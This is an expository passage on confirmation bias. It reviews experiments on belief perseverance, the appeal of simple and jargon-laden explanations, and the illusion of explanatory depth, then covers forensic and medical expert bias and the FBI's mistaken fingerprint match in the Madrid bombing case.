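If the students had gone back to their earlier opinions, the gap in the last two rows would be close to zero. Instead, two invented cases left a gap of 36 points, and the gap was nearly twice as large among students who had written an explanation. Each group in each column had only ten students, so these figures are rough. The extra effect of explaining was too small to distinguish from chance on one of the researchers' other two measures, but it was clear when they combined all three measures.

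Before the main experiment, Anderson and colleagues ran a similar one with 70 students, who estimated how good and bad firefighters had answered the original questions. The gap between the two estimates was 66 points among students who still trusted the cases and 37 among those who did not. The researchers concluded that discrediting the cases had hardly any effect, which overstates the result. They could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference, but with so few students they could easily have missed a real one. In the main experiment, students clearly gave up part of their belief.

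The students' explanations help show why the rest of their belief remained. Some wrote that a good firefighter braves danger to save people while a timid one stands by. Others wrote that a good firefighter weighs the risks while a reckless one rushes in and endangers everybody. Both explanations are plausible without the case studies, so students could stop believing the case studies and still find their explanation convincing. In the first experiment, students who wrote general explanations like these kept more of their belief than students who only summarised the cases. The main experiment showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

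The students seem to have understood that the cases were invented. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, they could all describe what they had been told, and none doubted it. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that the other half of the experiment would fail because nobody would believe the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues accepted that a particular student might have been right to keep the belief, since an invented case can draw attention to a real cause or remind someone of real evidence. But the researchers had decided at random which cases each student read, and the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so they could not both have been right. An engineer is in the same position if the log that first made them suspect the driver turns out to come from a different machine. The account of how the driver overwrites memory will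 still sound plausible, and the engineer may forget that there is no longer any reason to think it happened. Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people to explain the opposite result as well, a remedy covered with the trials of training and instructions.

### The appeal of a single cause

People also find some explanations more satisfying for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, such as when an explanation involves only one cause. In Lombrozo (2007), *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, students read about an alien called Treda who had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one of them. When the students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

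This could have been a sensible guess about probability, so Lombrozo gave 144 other students the frequencies. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had a second disease and 620 had a third. If aliens catch the second and third diseases independently, about 504 have both (610 × 620 ÷ 750). That makes the two-disease explanation about ten times as likely as the single disease, but 39% of students still chose the single disease. Eighteen students saw each of the eight versions, and the table gives the results for five of them.

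| How likely the two diseases were, compared with the single one | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|
| One fifteenth as likely | 94% |
| Slightly more likely | 89% |
| One and a half times as likely | 61% |
| Twice as likely | 67% |
| Ten times as likely | 39% |

The students paid attention to the frequencies, but as a group they chose as if the single disease were about four times as likely as the frequencies implied. In Bayesian terms, they gave it too high a prior. The fourfold estimate treats the share of students who chose an explanation as one person's degree of belief, which may not be right.

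To test whether students thought the single disease more likely or only found it more satisfying, Lombrozo asked some of them for the most *likely* explanation, using the version in which having both diseases was one and a half times as likely. Of these students, 46% still chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told another group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, even though the question was again which explanation was most satisfying. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they would otherwise have to work out the probability themselves. People investigating a crash would nearly always have to do so, because few companies record how often two particular faults occur together.

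Choosing an explanation may also affect what people remember. Lombrozo showed 108 students pictures of individual aliens with and without each disease, and later asked how common the diseases were. In the version where having two diseases was twice as likely as having the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Students who had chosen two diseases estimated 8% for the same disease, close to the true figure of about 7%. Lombrozo thought it unlikely that students chose the single disease because they already overestimated how common it was, since people who chose it when it was a good explanation did not overestimate it. But the students chose their own explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the choice or the overestimate came first.

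Preferring an explanation with a single cause is often reasonable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may use simplicity as a clue to probabilities they don't know. Suppose three independent faults each affect one server in a hundred. If one fault explains all the symptoms by itself, and the other two explain them only together, the single fault is a hundred times as likely as the pair. Simplicity is a misleading clue when faults are common, or when one fault makes another more likely.

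The preference for simple explanations is not universal either. In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) tipped over a bag of coloured chips next to a toy, and the toy's light and fan both came on. A blue chip could have turned on both, or a red chip and a green chip could have turned on one each. When the two explanations were equally likely, young children favoured the blue chip but adults did not, and probability alone could explain the adults' answers. The researchers had told the adults that the task was designed for children, which might have made them suspect a trick. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, the preference was strongest when the explanations had to account for two separate effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was weaker in another arrangement of causes and reversed in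 a third.

### Broad patterns and familiar causes

Some philosophers hold that a good explanation shows that a fact is an instance of a broad pattern. If ordinary people think so too, asking them to explain something should make them look for patterns, even unreliable ones.

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each description included a feature suited to cold places, such as heavy insulation, if the vehicle was a Dax, or to hot places if it was a Kez. For half the people this pattern always held, and for the other half it failed for two of the ten vehicles. Every vehicle also had its own colour, so anyone could get a perfect score by memorising the colours. After each answer, people learned the correct type, then either explained why the vehicle might be of that type or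 said aloud whatever they were thinking.

When the pattern had exceptions, explaining made learning harder. After up to 15 rounds, 52% of the people who explained had never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The people who explained had learned more about the climate features and less about the colours.

Asking people to explain might simply have suggested to them that there was a pattern to find. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues gave the comparison group the same hint by telling them they would have to explain later. The 164 volunteers learned which of ten people often gave to charity and which rarely did. Explaining made no difference when age and personality predicted this perfectly. When each pattern had two exceptions, people who explained as they went along made more errors, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54). They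 did particularly badly on the exceptions, even in the fifth and last round. In an earlier version, *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, the harm shrank over four rounds, so experience may help people notice exceptions they at first overlooked.

If eight of ten crashed servers were under heavy load, an engineer trying to explain the crashes may settle on load as the cause and forget that the other two were idle. Sometimes this does no harm, because the exceptions are noise. But the idle servers may be the only sign that something else is wrong.

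Asking people to explain can also turn their attention from data to mechanisms. Williams and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kuhn and Katz, in which students who had practised explaining causal claims were later more likely to justify such claims by describing how the cause might work. These students ignored relevant evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

People usually take these mechanisms from what they already know. Bonawitz, Chang and colleagues (2008) found that when the evidence was ambiguous, children blamed a stomach ache on food rather than stress. Similarly, adults in Tešić and Hahn's experiment were especially confident in a claim about how vaccines build immunity, and a number of them wrote that it agreed with what they already knew. Such agreement is mostly a good reason for confidence, but it can mislead people when they know only the usual causes and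 the real one is unusual.

### Technical words in empty explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied why people like explanations full of jargon they don't understand. Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other, with some finding that jargon made explanations more satisfying and others that it made them harder to follow. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when each happens.

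One of the explanations was about why some sweets give off sparks when people crush them. The least informative version was circular, since it only repeated that crushing causes light: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." In the complete version, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the sweet absorbs and gives off again as visible light. A minimal version fell somewhere between the two.

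The researchers put jargon into each kind of explanation, either by adding it to the plain text, for example by mentioning that "charged leptons collide", or by replacing plain words with it. The table shows how many points the jargon raised or lowered people's average ratings, compared with the same explanation without jargon.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
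|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.7 | +0.4 | No clear change | −0.5 |
| Minimal | No clear change | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Complete | No clear change | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. Without jargon, circular explanations received an average satisfaction rating of 2.8, compared with 4.4 for complete explanations. Adding jargon raised the rating of circular explanations to 3.5. Participants did not rate circular explanations as easier to understand with jargon, and rated them as harder to understand when jargon replaced plain words. The researchers did not test what participants had understood.

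Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when a plain circular explanation leaves something out, but assume that a technical term supplies what is missing. For example, people read that scented candles can change "base excision repair mechanisms", which leads to bladder cancer. They don't know what these mechanisms are, but assume that the mechanisms connect candles to cancer.

When 1,014 people rated how many gaps each explanation had, jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps and had a weaker effect on complete ones. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert in both kinds of explanation, so an impression of expertise can't explain why satisfaction rose only for circular ones. In two further experiments, the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". Readers could not have learned anything from the meaning of these words,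 but they still found circular explanations more satisfying with them. The effect also appeared when the explanations looked like social media posts.

Readers may take an unfamiliar technical term as a sign that specialists understand the matter, and they are often right. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that jargon also makes people more willing to defer to experts, which is usually good when they can't judge the science themselves. But people can also use a term when nobody has the explanation it seems to stand for. For example, "a race condition in the driver" sounds like a diagnosis because it names a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Someone who can't say which operations those are, however, has told a colleague little more than that the driver is to blame.

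### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works in much more detail than they do, an error known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down, step by step, how the devices worked. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts or the plots of films.

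Cruz and Lombrozo tested whether the same method reduces the appeal of jargon. They had 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon, and then write their own. Before writing, people rated the explanations with jargon about 1.1 points more satisfying than those without it. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.5 points. In another experiment, 1,026 people had to answer a follow-up question whose answer appeared only in the complete explanations. Among those who had read a circular explanation, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. Both tasks removed roughly half of the effect of jargon.

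Reading about a phenomenon in technical language also made people more confident that they could explain it well to others. But when they wrote their explanations, more than three-quarters left the jargon out. Before writing, this group expected ratings 0.8 points higher than people who had read plain text expected. After writing, the difference was less than 0.2 points, which was about right. When 421 other people rated the explanations, this group's scored only 0.1 points higher than those of the plain-text readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

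People generally underrated their own explanations, whatever they had read, although the researchers had predicted that jargon would make people overrate them. Jargon did make people worse at judging which things they could explain best.

These results may be compatible with Handley-Miner and Young's, in which trying to explain a claim made people believe it more. Cruz and Lombrozo asked how satisfying an explanation was, whereas Handley-Miner and Young asked whether a claim was true. Someone might discover while writing that they can't say how scented candles cause cancer, think less of the explanation they read, and still become more inclined to believe that they do. None of these studies measured both. Until one does, asking a colleague to go through a mechanism step by step looks like a good way to find gaps in an explanation, but not a safe test of whether it is true.

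### From a first guess to a settled wrong explanation

These experiments and the work on testing hypotheses together suggest how a guess could become a firm but mistaken belief. The table lists a possible sequence of steps and the evidence for each.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| An explanation with one familiar cause comes to mind first. | Moderate. People often favour such explanations, but the preference for a single cause depends on the problem. |
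| The person works out how it could be true and becomes surer of it. | Good for the increase in belief. It is less certain that this happens because other possibilities get less attention. |
| Technical terms hide the parts that nobody has explained. | Good for members of the public reading circular explanations. The experiments did not test specialists in their own field. |
| The person checks cases where the explanation predicts a yes, and counts each yes in its favour. | Good in number and card puzzles, where the yes was often worthless. |
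| The person overlooks cases that don't fit. | Good in sorting tasks with a few exceptions, though practice may reduce the problem. |
| The original evidence turns out to be worthless, but the belief remains. | Good, although people do give up part of the belief. |
| Colleagues hear the explanation and believe it, and the person takes their agreement as independent support. | Good for the colleagues' belief. The experiments did not test whether the person then counts it as support. |

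None of the experiments followed anyone through all these steps, so the order is a conjecture, and we can't tell from them how many wrong guesses make it through all of them. Most of the volunteers were students or members of the public who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar problem. An investigator with weeks to spend has more chances to notice a mistake, but also more time to add to the explanation.

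None of the steps requires anyone to want the explanation to be true, so a team with no conflicts of interest could still settle on the wrong cause this way.

### When explaining helps

Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, review evidence that explaining things helps people of many ages learn. For example, five- and six-year-olds are better at finding the moral of a story when they explain its main events, and adolescents understand biology better when they explain it to themselves as they study.

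Brockbank and Walker tested whether explaining helps people think of the right answer or recognise it. They showed 86 students eight fishing lures, each made of two shapes, and told them which had caught fish. Half the students explained each result and half described each lure. Lures with a pointed shape at the bottom caught fish. Of the students who explained, 51% found this rule, compared with 19% of those who described. The explainers did not remember the lures any better, so closer attention is unlikely to account for the difference.

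Everyone then rated six possible rules, shown next to the evidence. Both groups rated the correct rule very highly, with at most a small difference between them. Brockbank and Walker ran a second experiment to check for this difference, and concluded that explaining affects which ideas people come up with, but not how they judge ideas they are shown.

This fits Koehler's account fairly well. If explaining a claim raises confidence in it by drawing attention away from the alternatives, explaining should raise confidence less when all the alternatives are on the screen. The result also suggests that the harm and the benefit of explaining have a common source. The fishing rule was general and made mechanical sense, since hooks are pointed, so it was the kind of rule that explainers look for. The vehicles with exceptions required people to remember individual cases, which explainers neglect.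 An engineer can't tell in advance which kind of problem a crash will be.

Brockbank and Walker cite studies in which explaining made people less attentive to contrary evidence, but also others in which it helped them revise a belief when that evidence was strong enough. The children who blamed food for a stomach ache switched to blaming stress after seeing evidence for it. Brockbank and Walker also describe a study in which people worked on statistics problems with counterintuitive answers. Those who explained the answers did better than those who did not, even when everyone had already learned the correct method.

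Which fact people try to explain may matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues note that explaining an exception, rather than the cases that fit, can lead people to find a new pattern, as when an anomaly leads scientists to a better theory. For example, an engineer who believes that heavy load crashes servers has to look for another cause when she asks why two idle servers crashed.

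## Tests of working experts

Unlike most of the volunteers in the experiments so far, specialists have years of practice and may damage their careers if they are wrong. Most tests of whether this protects them from confirmation bias have involved forensic examiners.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decide whether the same finger made both. Forensic scientists call facts such as a suspect's confession *task-irrelevant information* because examiners don't need them to compare the prints. An examiner who knows such a fact may still take it as a hint about the result.

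Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, gave six fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each. The examiners had judged the same pairs before, in real cases, but didn't know this. Half of the pairs came with a story that contradicted the earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed. The examiners reversed six of their earlier decisions, four on the 24 pairs with a story and two on the 24 without one. The difference could easily be due to chance.

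In another study that year, Dror, Charlton and a colleague showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in an earlier case. This time the examiners were told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to the British Psychological Society, only one still called it a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

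Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, object that this study had only five participants and no control group, so we don't know how many examiners would have changed their minds anyway. The story was also more informative than a confession, because someone who believes a match is a notorious mistake has good reason to doubt it. Examiners, however, are supposed to report only what the prints show.

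A later experiment avoided several of these problems. Examiners often use a computer system that searches a database and lists the most similar prints, starting with the closest. Dror and three colleagues ran such searches and shuffled the lists before examiners saw them. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Because the order was random, the print's position must have caused the difference. In ordinary work the top print is more likely to be the right one, so the examiners were relying on a clue that usually helps.

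### One DNA mixture and seventeen analysts

When a sample contains DNA from several people, analysts have to judge which signals belong to whom, even though many people consider DNA analysis more objective than comparing fingerprints. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used such a mixture from a real gang-rape case. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and the men denied taking part. Under state law, prosecutors could use the attacker's testimony only if other evidence supported it. The analysts in the case concluded that one of the accused men "cannot be excluded" as a source of the DNA.

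Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts, who had nine years' experience on average, without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

The study shows clearly that DNA analysts can disagree about a mixture, since all 17 worked in the same laboratory and followed the same guidelines. It is weaker evidence that knowing about the plea bargain caused the original conclusion. The researchers did not randomly assign which analysts knew about the case, and they had only one conclusion to compare with the 17. The original analysts may have been among the few who would have reached that conclusion anyway. Dror and Hampikian cautioned that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

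### What the forensic studies found together

Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed this research in 2019. They found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, 11 of them on fingerprints, and judged two of the 29 too flawed to be useful. The table covers the studies in which practitioners or trainees took part.

| What the researchers varied | Studies that found an influence |
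|---|---|
| Information about the suspect or the crime | 9 of 11 |
| How examiners received samples for comparison | 4 of 4 |
| Knowledge of someone else's earlier decision | 4 of 4 |

The Innocence Project researchers describe several studies in an article for CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics. One tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton could affect anthropologists' judgement of its sex. Others compared giving examiners hair from a single suspect with giving them a "line-up" of hair from several people.

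A fault in one experiment can't easily explain similar results across so many disciplines. But the table counts studies and doesn't show how large the influence was, and studies that find no influence are less likely to be published. Curley and colleagues add that many samples were small, some statistical tests were unsuitable, and none of the studies explained how people were assigned to groups. Many studies also took place in artificial conditions, where examiners may have lacked their usual tools.

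### Does expertise reduce the bias?

Expertise makes people more accurate. In a test of 37 fingerprint experts described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints*, the experts recognised just over 92% of true matches and wrongly matched 0.68% of very similar prints from other people. But someone can be accurate on most prints and still be swayed by a story when judging the hard ones. To see whether experts are less biased, researchers have to measure how much the same information changes the judgments of experts and novices.

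The few studies that have done so disagree:

- Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim told people what another examiner had supposedly concluded about pairs of fingerprints. This influenced novices more than experts. Novices who received such information made 46 errors and experts made four. The experts became more reluctant to declare a match, which protects innocent suspects but can let guilty ones go.
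- In a 2019 study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally when they examined a mock crime scene.
- *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* tested whether examiners thought a print was clear enough to use. They were more likely to reject it if they knew that someone else had, and certified examiners were influenced less, though not completely protected.
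- Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint experts and students a full summary of a mock crime, a summary without the task-irrelevant details, or no summary. The summaries made no detectable difference to anyone's decisions.

Pena and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that all case information biases all examiners. It doesn't show that the information is harmless, since details of an invented crime may matter less to examiners than those of a real one. The study also found that expertise can be narrow. The fingerprint experts were much better than students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing shoeprints.

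Bias can survive training partly because examiners seldom find out that they were wrong. In casework, nobody knows for certain who left the print. An examiner who matches a print to a suspect who has confessed will usually see a conviction, and may take it as confirmation of the match.

### Facial recognition searches

Police increasingly use software to compare a face from a security camera with a database of photographs. The software returns a list of possible matches, and a person decides whether any is right. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether other information on the screen affects this decision. Their 149 participants were American adults recruited online, not trained examiners.

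Each participant did two searches. In both, they compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates, rated how similar each one looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and said which, if any, was the criminal. None of the candidates was the criminal. In one search, each candidate came with a score that was supposedly the software's confidence rating for the match. In the other, each came with a fact about his past. The researchers assigned the scores and facts at random.

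| Information shown with the face | Average similarity | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.2 | 35% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.6 | 32% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.2 | 34% |
| Had committed similar crimes | 3.5 | 51% |
| Was already in prison at the time | 3.2 | 26% |
| Had served in the military | 3.1 | 23% |

The confidence score changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they identified. People were more than twice as likely to pick a candidate with a criminal record as one with military service, although the record's effect on similarity ratings was less certain. Stewart and Kukucka can't say why the two kinds of information had different effects. One search used only white faces and the other only black faces, which may explain the difference.

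The participants may also not have read very carefully. Of the 149, 128 made at least two errors on six simple statements about what they had seen. This might explain why a quarter of those who identified someone chose a man who was in prison at the time of the crime.

A real confidence score, unlike a candidate's past, is evidence about whether two faces match, so a sensible user should give it some weight. But then the user's decision is no longer an independent check on the software. If a court hears that the software found a match and that an examiner confirmed it, the court may count the software's result twice.

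Knowing another person's opinion can have a similar effect. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 online volunteers short videos of people walking down a corridor and asked whether a face was the one they had just seen. Sometimes volunteers first learned what someone with exceptional face recognition had supposedly decided. When that person had correctly reported a match, volunteers were more accurate, more confident and faster. Those who scored higher on a face recognition test were influenced just as much. But only one volunteer scored well enough to count as exceptional, so the study gives little evidence about the specialists some police forces employ.

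### Can background information make examiners more accurate?

Correct information should often lead to better answers, and some forensic scientists think researchers have been too quick to treat its influence as a fault. In a review, Curley and colleagues point out that police usually have some reason to suspect the person whose prints they send in, so most pairs of prints probably match. An examiner who leans towards a match will therefore be right more often. They also describe an experiment in which people comparing fingerprints declared more matches when the crime was serious but were no less accurate overall.

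Examiners also need some background to decide what to test. The Open University's *CSI*, an article by two of the review's authors, mentions a rape and murder case in which detectives told a laboratory to look only for semen, so it missed blood that turned out to be crucial. Knowing more about the case might have helped, but another reason for the mistake was that the laboratory accepted the detectives' idea of what mattered.

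Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, examined the argument with a statistical model. Prints from the same finger are usually more similar than prints from different fingers, but the two groups overlap, so examiners need a threshold of similarity above which they declare a match. Examiners who already suspect someone may lower this threshold, which makes a match more likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent.

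Seeing case details can improve an examiner's record and still do harm. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of fingerprints, 900 pairs come from the same finger. Without case details, examiners declare a match for 90% of the same-finger pairs and 1% of the different-finger pairs. With case details, they lower their threshold and declare a match for 95% of the same-finger pairs and 5% of the different-finger pairs.

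| | Without case details | With case details |
|---|---|---|
| True matches missed | 90 | 45 |
| False matches declared | 1 | 5 |
| Total errors | 91 | 50 |

When the examiners know the case details, they make far fewer errors, but they wrongly match five innocent people instead of one. The likelihood ratio of a declared match also falls from 90 to 19, so their evidence is worth less. A jury that doesn't know about the change will give the match too much weight. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports Thompson's conclusion that, in the full model, lower thresholds caused by task-irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

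Jurors may also hear about the confession separately. If the confession helped to produce the fingerprint match, they will count it once as a confession and again as part of the match. This is the double counting described with the formal models, but between two people. Thompson calls this the *criminalist's paradox*, because examiners who try to be right more often can make the verdict less reliable. The review by Curley and colleagues describes the case of Josiah Sutton, who was wrongly convicted of rape. The victim's identification influenced the DNA analysis, and the DNA results may in turn have influenced the victim's testimony.

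Unlike a fingerprint examiner, an engineer investigating a crash is supposed to combine all the evidence. But a manager who asks a memory specialist for an independent opinion learns less than it seems if the specialist blames the driver partly because everyone else does.

### Scientists who review research

Scientists who review papers for journals judge evidence on subjects they know well. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to assess one of several versions of a paper about the effects of rewards. All the versions described the same method, but some reported results that supported the behaviourist view, while others reported the opposite, mixed results or no results. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method 4.2 on average when the results supported the behaviourist view and 2.4 when they contradicted it.

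The paper also contained a small inconsistency that Mahoney had not intended. About 71% of the reviewers who read unfavourable results noticed it, compared with 25% of those who read favourable ones. Reviewers checked the paper more closely when its results went against their views, just as people in the other experiments spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. But the groups of reviewers were small, their members often disagreed with each other, and Mahoney inferred their views from the journal instead of asking them.

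In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler (not the Koehler who studied explanation and confidence) gave science graduate students background information that led them to hold strong or weak beliefs about invented scientific questions. He then had them judge research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs as better, especially if those beliefs were strong. They had no history with these questions and little reason to care about the answers, so expectation alone is probably enough to produce the effect.

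Koehler also surveyed researchers who study telepathy and similar claims, along with sceptics of that work. Again, scientists rated a report more highly when its findings matched their beliefs. In both studies the effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. An editor might therefore get fairer reviews by asking reviewers specific questions.

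Koehler used a Bayesian analysis to show that a surprising result can be a legitimate reason to suspect the method, so he did not conclude that the scientists were irrational. But he also gave reasons against judging studies this way. If every reviewer marks down surprising studies, other scientists may never see the evidence that would correct a shared mistake.

Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test and found a smaller difference. For *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, they sent each of more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented paper. The first version reported that a treatment made a difference, and the second reported that it did not. Reviewers recommended publishing the first version 97% of the time and the second 80%. They scored the methods, which were identical, 8.2 out of 10 in the first version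 and 7.5 in the second, and found about twice as many planted errors in the second. The reviewers may have preferred positive findings rather than results they expected, since the researchers did not choose them by their beliefs.

### Doctors who look for support for a first diagnosis

Doctors, unlike reviewers of a finished paper, have to decide which information to collect. In *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick with wrong preliminary diagnoses* (Mendel and colleagues, 2011), 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students read about a patient who seemed severely depressed but in fact had Alzheimer's disease. After making a preliminary diagnosis, they could ask for more information, some of which supported depression and some Alzheimer's. They then gave a final diagnosis.

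Only 13% of the psychiatrists looked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, compared with 25% of the students. The table shows how often people got the final diagnosis wrong, depending on how they searched.

| Information they mainly asked for | Psychiatrists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the first diagnosis | 70% | 63% |
| Both sides equally | 47% | 27% |
| Against the first diagnosis | 27% | 26% |

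Experience may have made one-sided searches less common, but it did not make them safer. The 70% figure comes from only about ten psychiatrists. Participants also chose how to search, so those who looked only for supporting evidence may already have been surer of the wrong answer. Many psychiatrists who searched evenly still got it wrong, so one-sided searching can explain only some of the errors.

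### Experts' beliefs about their own bias

A *bias blind spot* is the belief that one is less biased than other people. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) looked for it by surveying 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. About 71% agreed that bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% said the same of their own discipline, and only 26% thought bias might affect their own judgements.

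Some of these examiners may be right about themselves, because disciplines differ and some people are probably less biased than their colleagues. The questions also differed slightly, since bias can be a concern for a profession even if it affects only a minority. But if bias is common enough to worry most examiners, it is unlikely that nearly three-quarters of them are free of it.

Examiners can't tell by introspection whether bias affected their judgment. In the experiment with shuffled lists, the top print may have looked like a better match to them, and those who remember comparing it carefully will be right. Yet most of the examiners in the survey believed either that they were immune to bias or that they could reduce it by trying to set their expectations aside. Fewer than half supported blind testing, in which examiners work without the information that might bias them.

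## Records of technical errors

Some records of real errors preserve what people thought before they knew the outcome, so it is possible to see how their mistakes developed.

### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI through Interpol. The FBI Laboratory concluded that one print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police found that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

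The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General later investigated the mistake. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) draws on about 70 interviews. The investigators could also compare the blurred print from the bag with both men's fingerprints to work out which features the FBI examiners had seen correctly.

Terry Green, the first examiner, first marked seven places on the blurred print where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. A computer searched for similar prints in databases covering more than 47 million people, and Mayfield came fourth on one of its lists of 20 candidates. Green then compared the two prints and charted 15 features that seemed to match.

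Ten of these were real features in roughly the same positions on both men's fingers, and other FBI examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how often such resemblances occur. In the scattered reports of similar prints from different people, no more than eight or nine features agreed.

The rival explanation was that the computer had found a similar print from someone else. A search returns the most similar prints in the database, whether or not the person who left the print is in it. A close resemblance is much weaker evidence when it comes from a search than when police check someone they already suspect. Suppose that one finger in 100 million would resemble the blurred print this closely by chance. If police check all ten of a suspect's fingers, the chance of a false match is one in ten million. A search of the prints of 47 million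 people, who have about 470 million fingers, would turn up about five false matches.

After noticing the ten similarities, Green began to see others that weren't there. He marked five more features in unclear parts of the blurred print, and Daoud's finger turned out to have none of them. Green hadn't marked any of these five before he saw Mayfield's print. He had marked seven others by then, and he later changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. His original reading had been right in four of those five cases.

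This is the clearest evidence of confirmation bias in the case, because the search record preserved how Green read the print before he had a candidate in mind. Changing a reading isn't always a mistake. A clear print can help an examiner read a blurred one if both come from the same finger, but Green was still trying to find out whether they did. He told investigators that he normally ignored his original markings during a comparison, so he never had to ask why they had been wrong.

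The examiners also explained away differences. The upper left part of the blurred print did not match Mayfield's at all, and they decided that it came from a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person. Yet the ridges continued consistently across the gap, which suggested a single touch. Under the FBI's rules, one difference without a valid explanation should have ruled out a match. The Inspector General thought many of the explanations were plausible individually, but found that together they required too many coincidences.

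### Four examiners and one opinion

John Massey checked the identification knowing that Green had already made it. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, then reviewed their work and agreed. He later admitted that his high regard for both men had biased him. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither completed a comparison. Wieners told investigators that in about three years as head, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a checker, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

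In May a judge ordered an outside examination. Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses from three experts the FBI Laboratory had recommended, and he also identified the print as Mayfield's. Moses later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew the FBI's conclusion, and his check was not independent either. Even independent examiners might have made this mistake, though, because they would have seen the same misleading resemblance.

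The Spanish police had been doubtful for weeks. On 13 April they reported that their comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The Inspector General found that the FBI Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" on 15 April, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. On 21 April Wieners went to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. The Spanish had found eight similarities but also several differences, including in the upper left part of the print, and Wieners had an explanation for each difference. He left expecting them to agree eventually. Two Spanish officials who were there said they had only promised to look again.

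FBI agents found nothing else to connect Mayfield with the bombings and no record that he had travelled to Spain. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". The agents thought he might have travelled under a false name, or touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain. Either was possible, but the lack of other evidence should have made them less sure about the fingerprint. The Inspector General did not blame the agents for pursuing Mayfield while the laboratory kept telling them it was certain of the match.

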